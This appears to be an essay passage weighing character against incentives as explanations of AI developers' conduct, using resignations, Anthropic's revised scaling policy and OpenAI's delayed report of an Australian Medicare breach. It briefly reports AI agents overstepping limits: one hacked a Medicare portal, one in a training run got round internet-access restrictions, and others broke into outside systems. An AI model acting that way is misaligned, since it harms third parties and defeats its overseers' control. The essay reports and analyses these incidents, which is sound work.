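In September the Financial Times reported on the psychological strain of working on AI risk. In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) writes that the newspaper found several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought professional counselling. The headline refers to AI developers, but the institute tests other organisations' models, so its employees may be frightened by a technology they have no part in making. Four people familiar with the matter also mentioned the intense work before each new model's release, which can exhaust people whatever they think about the future.

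Distress among developers would be harder to dismiss, but it might not change what they do. An engineer may lie awake worrying about the danger, and perhaps feel guilty, but the public is no safer if she then spends the day making the model more powerful. Another may sleep well because she persuaded her team to postpone a release. If Coxon is right, fear may also keep some developers in their jobs. He told New York magazine that working at a lab is a way of coping with powerlessness, because people who can watch the next model being trained feel a little safer.

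Unease can also come late. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon announced his resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," and added that he was not sure. Critics could reasonably ask why a senior person at OpenAI had not asked himself this before, but Clark was talking about speed and may have worried about other dangers for years.

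### Are the warnings marketing?

The suspicion that AI companies' warnings are partly advertising came up again in November, when at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless just before its stock-market debut. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that they accused the company of using an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a reputation for caution could be worth a lot of money.

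One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He thinks the danger is real, but he complains in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about AI that improves itself while boasting to investors that their work on it is a "competitive advantage". NDTV reports that warnings, including one about a threat to humanity's existence, fill 94 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. These warnings are weak evidence of either conscience or salesmanship, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

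Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants employees to object more, gives sceptics another example in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would let the federal government stop the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court that the risk was imminent, and it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it. Even so, people have grounds to doubt a company that asks for regulation in public but proposes a weak version in private.

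The marketing explanation is plausible for some warnings. An executive who signs a letter about possibly slowing down one day gets credit for caution and gives up nothing. The resignations are much harder to explain this way. Hitzig complained about advertisements and Turner about a military contract, neither of which makes a model sound impressive. Robinson told a national radio audience that OpenAI's precautions were not "in the right ballpark", which is not something the company would want said to promote its products.

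Former employees can have interests of their own, including fame and new careers. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies and would benefit if governments made audits compulsory. But he probably founded it because he already thought audits were needed. He could also have stayed at OpenAI, whose shares have become far more valuable since he left in 2024.

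### Leverage that staff have hardly used

In September, Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to get workers to hold companies to their safety commitments collectively. She urged those who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that they have a lot of leverage, because top researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to walk out. US labour law gives even two employees acting together over working conditions some protection against dismissal. That protection would not cover a strike over a safety issue unconnected with their working conditions, though a company would still find the strikers hard to replace.

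A union could also weaken the replaceability argument. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to build a model whose reasoning nobody could monitor, neither group would have to worry that the other company would build it first. Astral Codex Ten admits that such a deal might be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

This leverage makes AI developers harder to defend, because a researcher whom companies compete to hire has a much weaker excuse for keeping quiet than a junior employee with a mortgage. Astral Codex Ten also warns that the leverage may not last long, because AI could begin to replace researchers as soon as 2027.

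The lack of a strike does not prove that these researchers are indifferent. Some believe their company is already doing the right thing, and others think a pause would be a mistake. Those who do want a pause face the same problem as any group of workers, because a strike by one person achieves little and each has to trust that enough others will join. The 1,386 signatures solved part of this problem by showing many of them who else was concerned, but they did not show who would walk out.

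## Telling character from incentives

Jacob Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the danger to heart, and that Anthropic's staff felt trapped in a race. Both companies were doing much the same thing: training increasingly capable models and selling access to them. If he was right, the same conduct came from the staff's attitudes at OpenAI and from competitive pressure at Anthropic, and nobody could have learned this from what the companies released.

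### Why conduct alone rarely decides

People who see only the conduct tend to blame the person. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris published experiments in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader. Students tended to infer that the writer of a pro-Castro essay liked Castro, even when they knew the writer had been assigned that side. Psychologists later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. Someone reading about a harmful AI product is in a similar position, because news reports describe the harm but seldom the deadline or the manager's order behind it.

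This is a reason to distrust quick verdicts on developers' characters, though those verdicts may still be right. Developers also have a motive to overstate the role of incentives, since blaming the AI race or their boss can relieve them of guilt.

The problem of many hands makes it harder still to infer character from results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article on the many public officials who contribute to a government's decisions. He thought individuals could still be responsible for those decisions. He wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion was an excuse, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation.

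*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) lists four barriers to accountability in computing: the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The temptation to blame the computer has grown now that newspapers write about "rogue" agents as if no company were responsible for them.

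Many hands can produce a bad result without a single careless person. Suppose 40 engineers each make one decision about a product, and each decision has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The chance of at least one serious flaw is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of such products would be seriously flawed, even though each engineer was right 99% of the time. Critics could still blame whoever decided that nobody needed to check the whole product.

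Research on other workplaces suggests that neither character nor incentives is enough by itself to explain unethical conduct. Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010) pooled more than 30 years of studies and found that unethical choices at work were linked to three groups of possible causes. They called these bad apples (personal traits), bad cases (features of the moral issue, such as how much harm would follow) and bad barrels (the workplace). They also called for more studies that measure all three together, because without them it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Their meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to expect that AI developers' conduct has only one kind of cause, but it does not show how large a part character plays at a frontier lab.

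### The replacement test

A better approach is to ask what would happen if only the people or only the rules changed. Character and institutions can both matter. Character matters if other people in the same jobs would act differently, and institutions matter if the same people would act differently under other rules.

The two explanations also predict different things that outsiders can sometimes observe:

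| Situation | If character is the main cause | If incentives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone new takes over a post | Conduct changes with the person | Conduct stays much the same |
| The same staff come under a new rule | They obey only where somebody checks | They change quickly, and many welcome the rule |
| Several companies face the same pressure | They differ according to who works there | They come to resemble one another |
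| Taking care would cost the company nothing | Staff still neglect it | Staff usually take care |
| A developer moves to a less pressured employer | The carelessness continues | The developer becomes more careful |

Developers' choices probably reveal the most about their character when acting responsibly would require no sacrifice. An engineer who rushes a safety test before a launch may have had no time, but lack of time is a weaker excuse for also ignoring a user's complaint during a quiet month.

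The test depends on who the "other people" are. If a lab replaced its staff with the next applicants on its list, conduct might not change, because the replacements would also have chosen to apply there. It might change a great deal if the replacements were nurses who had learned to train models. Critics who say that developers are unusual need the comparison with nurses. A chief executive deciding whether to dismiss somebody needs to know how the next applicant would behave in the same job.

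The test also identifies causes, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. If nine out of ten people would have released the same unsafe product under the same pressure, the pressure explains the release well, but releasing it may still have been wrong.

### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how strongly a lab's conduct supports one explanation over another. The character explanation for why a lab keeps building a technology that many experts fear is that most of its staff feel little responsibility. The incentives explanation is that most of them feel responsible, but competition and their employer's authority keep them at work. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two equally likely.

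The first piece of evidence is that most staff keep building. Suppose this has a probability of 0.95 if the character explanation is right and 0.90 if the incentives explanation is right. The probability of the character explanation then becomes

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

An observer learns almost nothing about AI developers' character from the fact that they keep developing AI, because the character and incentive explanations both predict it. This is the main weakness of arguing from that fact alone.

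The second piece of evidence is that more than a thousand staff sign a letter calling for the means to slow down. Suppose this has a probability of 0.2 if most staff feel little responsibility and 0.6 if most feel a lot. The observer multiplies the odds, which are the probability of the character explanation divided by that of the incentives explanation:

(0.95 ÷ 0.90) × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.35

Odds of 0.35 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 26%, so the letter has moved the observer a long way towards incentives.

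But if signing carries little risk, perhaps because the chief executive has signed too, people who feel little responsibility may also sign. Suppose this raises the probability of a thousand signatures under the character explanation from 0.2 to 0.5.

| | Signing is costly | Signing is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter if character is the cause | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the letter if incentives are the cause | 0.6 | 0.6 |
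| Probability of the character explanation, starting from 50% | 26% | 47% |
| Probability of the character explanation, starting from 80% | 58% | 78% |

All these numbers are invented, and a critic could reasonably choose others. The real "Pacing the Frontier" letter probably falls between the two columns, since executives signed it but nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. The last row shows why people can read the same letter and still disagree. Someone who already had a low opinion of developers would think the character explanation more likely even if the signers had something to lose by signing.

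The calculation leaves out the possibility that both explanations are partly right. It also requires each piece of evidence to be independent of the others. Some of the people who signed the letter later resigned, so treating the letter and the resignations as two separate signs of conscience would count those people twice.

### What developers have the power to change

If incentives are the explanation, something must stop well-meaning developers from acting responsibly. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, gave the example of developers who discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting the discrimination may make the tool perform worse, and managers who are told about it may be indifferent or even threaten to replace the developers. Strümke and her co-authors based the example on developers who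 had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

They call this a social dilemma, meaning that society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each person would lose so much by doing so that people refrain. They assume that a developer puts keeping the job ahead of building ethical AI. Companies face a similar dilemma, because one that slows down to examine its product may fall behind competitors.

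The incentives explanation depends partly on character. A developer who put ethics first would refuse the work and accept dismissal, so the dilemma exists only for people who put their jobs first. Strümke and colleagues regard that priority as ordinary and compare it to billions of people acting against agreed climate goals. They may be right that it is unrealistic to expect more of AI developers than of everyone else. On this explanation, then, developers have ordinary consciences in a job that requires better ones, which is close to what Reich meant by a gap between conscience and power.

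They propose a compulsory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. Mittelstadt also supports licensing for some systems, but Strümke and colleagues emphasise its effect on the threat of replacement. An employer could not easily replace a developer who refused to break the profession's code, because every other licensed developer would be bound by it too. Licensing would therefore undermine both the manager's threat and the replaceability argument, but only if it covered everybody who could do the job, including people in other countries. Strümke and colleagues offer no data, and they acknowledge that professional codes might achieve less than they hope.

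Developers often say that ethics is somebody else's problem. Nichol and colleagues would probably class this as moral disengagement, but Strümke and colleagues suggest that developers may say it to avoid being held liable for something they have no power to fix.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give some evidence of that lack of power in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 people who worked with software, mostly in North America and Europe, about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. In the survey, 17 people wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The outcome depended partly on how much of the business the concern called into question. One interviewee reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. Because there had been several well-publicised crane accidents, the company investigated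 at once and found a data-entry error. Another wanted a virtual-reality product to work for people with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. A third, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in raising this, because he thought the founders would simply let him leave.

All three had noticed a moral problem. The first succeeded because the company also wanted safe cranes, whereas the third would have had to persuade the company to close. The incentives explanation predicts such differences. Widder and colleagues also found that money worries, insecure immigration status and workplace culture limited what people could do. An engineer whose right to live in a country depends on her job risks much more by objecting than a citizen with savings does.

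But the researchers had asked for volunteers with ethical concerns, so they could not learn how many engineers had none. Their study shows that some conscientious people lack power, but not that most people in the industry are conscientious. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 software developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Their regret suggests a conscience, but they may have had the power to refuse the work and not used it.

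*Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) describes tech workers as "a scarce and valuable asset" who therefore have power. But even a leading frontier AI researcher mostly has the power to leave or bargain, and she may be unable to stop a launch on her own.

### Anthropic's broken pledge

The replacement test can also apply to companies' decisions. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

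Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave an institutional reason, "a collective action problem" in which one developer pauses, others continue with weaker protections, and the least careful then set the pace for everyone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

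Anthropic's leadership changed less than its circumstances between making the promise to pause and dropping it. Dario Amodei was chief executive both times, which fits the incentives explanation. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when it has strong incentives to continue. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen that they would improve. It also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge before the pressure it anticipated had forced it to.

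Competition was not the only consideration. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, thought making specific commitments had been a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Someone else in his position might have argued for keeping them, so his individual judgement may have mattered. That judgement was not necessarily irresponsible. If he was right that one developer pausing alone would make the world less safe, a responsible person could have reached the same conclusion.

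Anthropic also took on new duties, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and external review of some of those reports. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to add them. But Anthropic described its new safety goals as "not hard commitments", and it revised the policy four more times by 8 July. A rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes, whatever the character of its leaders.

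The policy makes the incentives explanation easier to test. Anthropic says it will aim to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry wherever it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If its rivals verifiably followed them and Anthropic still did not, competition would no longer be a good explanation for Anthropic's conduct.

### Pauses and calls for coordination

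Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic did some of what competition was supposed to prevent, pausing parts of their training without waiting for the whole industry to agree. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped much more in September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

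These pauses count against the strongest version of the incentives explanation, in which no company can stop alone. They are weaker evidence of good character, because both companies acted after their own agents had broken into other people's systems. By then a pause would also have helped reassure regulators and customers, so the companies had a new incentive to pause, whatever their leaders felt. A pause before any accident would have been stronger evidence of the leaders' character.

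A longer slowdown would cost much more. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that agreeing on a pause among themselves could raise antitrust concerns.

Fear of antitrust law may be a real obstacle or a convenient excuse. One way to tell is whether the companies try to remove the obstacle. Anthropic has said it wants a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models together, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for safety rules that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. These requests are easy to make. If governments let the labs coordinate legally and gave them a way to check on one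 another, and the labs then found a new reason not to slow down, their leaders' character would look like a better explanation than it does now.

### The delay in telling Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Documents that the government tabled in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address the public uses to report security problems. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

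The delay therefore had two parts:

19 June to 12 August: 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach

12 August to 10 September: 29 days before it told anyone in Australia

The 54 days reflect a failure to monitor the agents. If OpenAI's staff did not know about the breach, they could not have reported it, though they may have been careless not to look sooner. The 29 days are more relevant to character, because somebody knew about the breach by then.

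OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him adding that people had been thinking of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. If that is true, OpenAI's staff, like many of the developers Griffin interviewed, did not recognise the moral choices in their technical work. In Rest's terms, that would be a lapse of sensitivity more than of motivation. But Kwon was defending his employer, and staff who wanted to avoid embarrassment could have given the same reason.

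The Australian government's response offers a rough version of the first replacement question, since its officials had no AI product to protect. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the national AI Safety Institute, its security chief replied that the agency had first worked to verify and contain the problem. He had also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

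So people with quite different incentives also wanted to establish the facts before telling others, and to control the publicity. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's delay reflects something peculiar to AI developers. But the comparison is inexact, because the officials acted on the fault within days and were reporting to their own superiors, while OpenAI was keeping the news from the victim.

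OpenAI's own conduct is evidence on the second replacement question. After the criticism, it decided to notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. The week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Much the same company behaved very differently under a new rule, as the incentives explanation predicts. But OpenAI had also begun monitoring its training runs in real time, and the prime minister had publicly rebuked it, so the rule cannot explain the whole change. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government was also considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, a possibility that would make any company report the next breach sooner.

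Anthropic told the inquiry that it would notify the authorities within days if it found a similar breach. Reporting that quickly would support the character explanation if Anthropic did it under the rules OpenAI faced before the scandal. But Anthropic has found no such breach in Australia, and by October every lab knew the consequences of waiting to report one.

The Medicare delay also illustrates the problem of many hands. Kwon spoke of what "people" were thinking, and the public accounts of the hearing do not name whoever decided to keep investigating. *The Problem of Many Hands*, an online guide, distinguishes blame for past harm from responsibility for preventing future harm. A company can assign responsibility for prevention even when it is impossible to determine who was to blame. It could, for example, make one named person responsible for warning the victim of every breach within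 two days.

### How character and incentives shape each other

Character and incentives can also shape each other. Imagine a lab with 1,000 staff, half of them cautious people who often ask to delay a launch, which the lab's managers dislike. Each year 20% of the cautious staff leave, compared with 10% of the others, and the lab fills the vacancies from a pool of applicants that is half cautious. After five years, about 41% of the staff are cautious, and the share eventually settles at a third.

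If cautious people leave a lab early, a survey would find its staff less cautious than the pool it recruits from, even though nobody's character has changed. Critics would be right that the staff were different, but hiring more cautious people wouldn't solve the problem, because they would leave early too. Promotion can have a stronger effect. If managers promote whoever ships on time, the least cautious people will come to set the deadlines, and the next recruits will experience those deadlines as institutional pressure.

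Selection can also work in the other direction. A lab with a reputation for safety, such as Anthropic, may attract people who are already worried about AI. That would help explain why many of its staff signed the July letter, even if working there doesn't make anyone more conscientious.

People also change on the job. A developer who skips a safety check in an emergency and sees no harm result may skip the next one without an emergency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers at NASA had gradually come to accept damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights had returned safely. On this account, a disposition that looks like a personal failing may have been learned from an institution over several years. The engineering students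 Cech studied, whose interest in the people who use machines faded during their degrees, may be an early example.

Individuals influence their colleagues too. *How When and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps et al., 2006) reviews research on how one negative member can damage a group's cooperation and creativity. It covers ordinary work teams, not the ethics of AI. But if a team leader sneers at every question about users, her colleagues may stop asking, so her character becomes part of the conditions they work under.

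These influences make the replacement test harder to apply once a company is some years old. The people fit the rules because the rules helped to select and train them. Changing the rules may then have little effect at first, even if they were the original cause, and the effect of changing the people may soon wear off. The test works best on new companies, on new recruits before they have settled in, and after sudden shocks such as the one OpenAI had in Australia.

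### Different causes, different remedies

If developers do not notice whom their work affects, training might help, particularly if it is closer to the disturbing stories Nahar and colleagues used than to a page of principles. If they notice and do not care, a company could hire and promote other people. Neither remedy would have done much for the engineer at the payday lender, who already knew what was wrong. Widder and colleagues conclude that efforts to improve ethics in technology should do less to help engineers spot problems and more to help them gain the collective power to solve them.

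Institutional remedies include licences, protection for staff who refuse work, legal permission for companies to slow down together, and penalties for concealing accidents. These remedies can fail if the people they apply to do not share their purpose. The data scientists who skipped the fairness sections of their templates were ignoring a rule, and Strümke and colleagues expect companies to search for loopholes in regulations.

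A government that mistakes one cause for the other may choose the wrong remedy. It may blame a few reckless executives and be satisfied when they resign, although their successors will face the same shareholders. Or it may attribute everything to competition and leave a reckless executive in place for years while it negotiates a treaty.

Some measures would be useful whichever explanation is right. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. Such a law would give careless staff a reason to report incidents, and would make it clear to careful staff that they must. It would still depend on someone at the company looking for incidents and admitting what they found. Kwon agreed at the hearing that, without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have discovered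 the Medicare breach.
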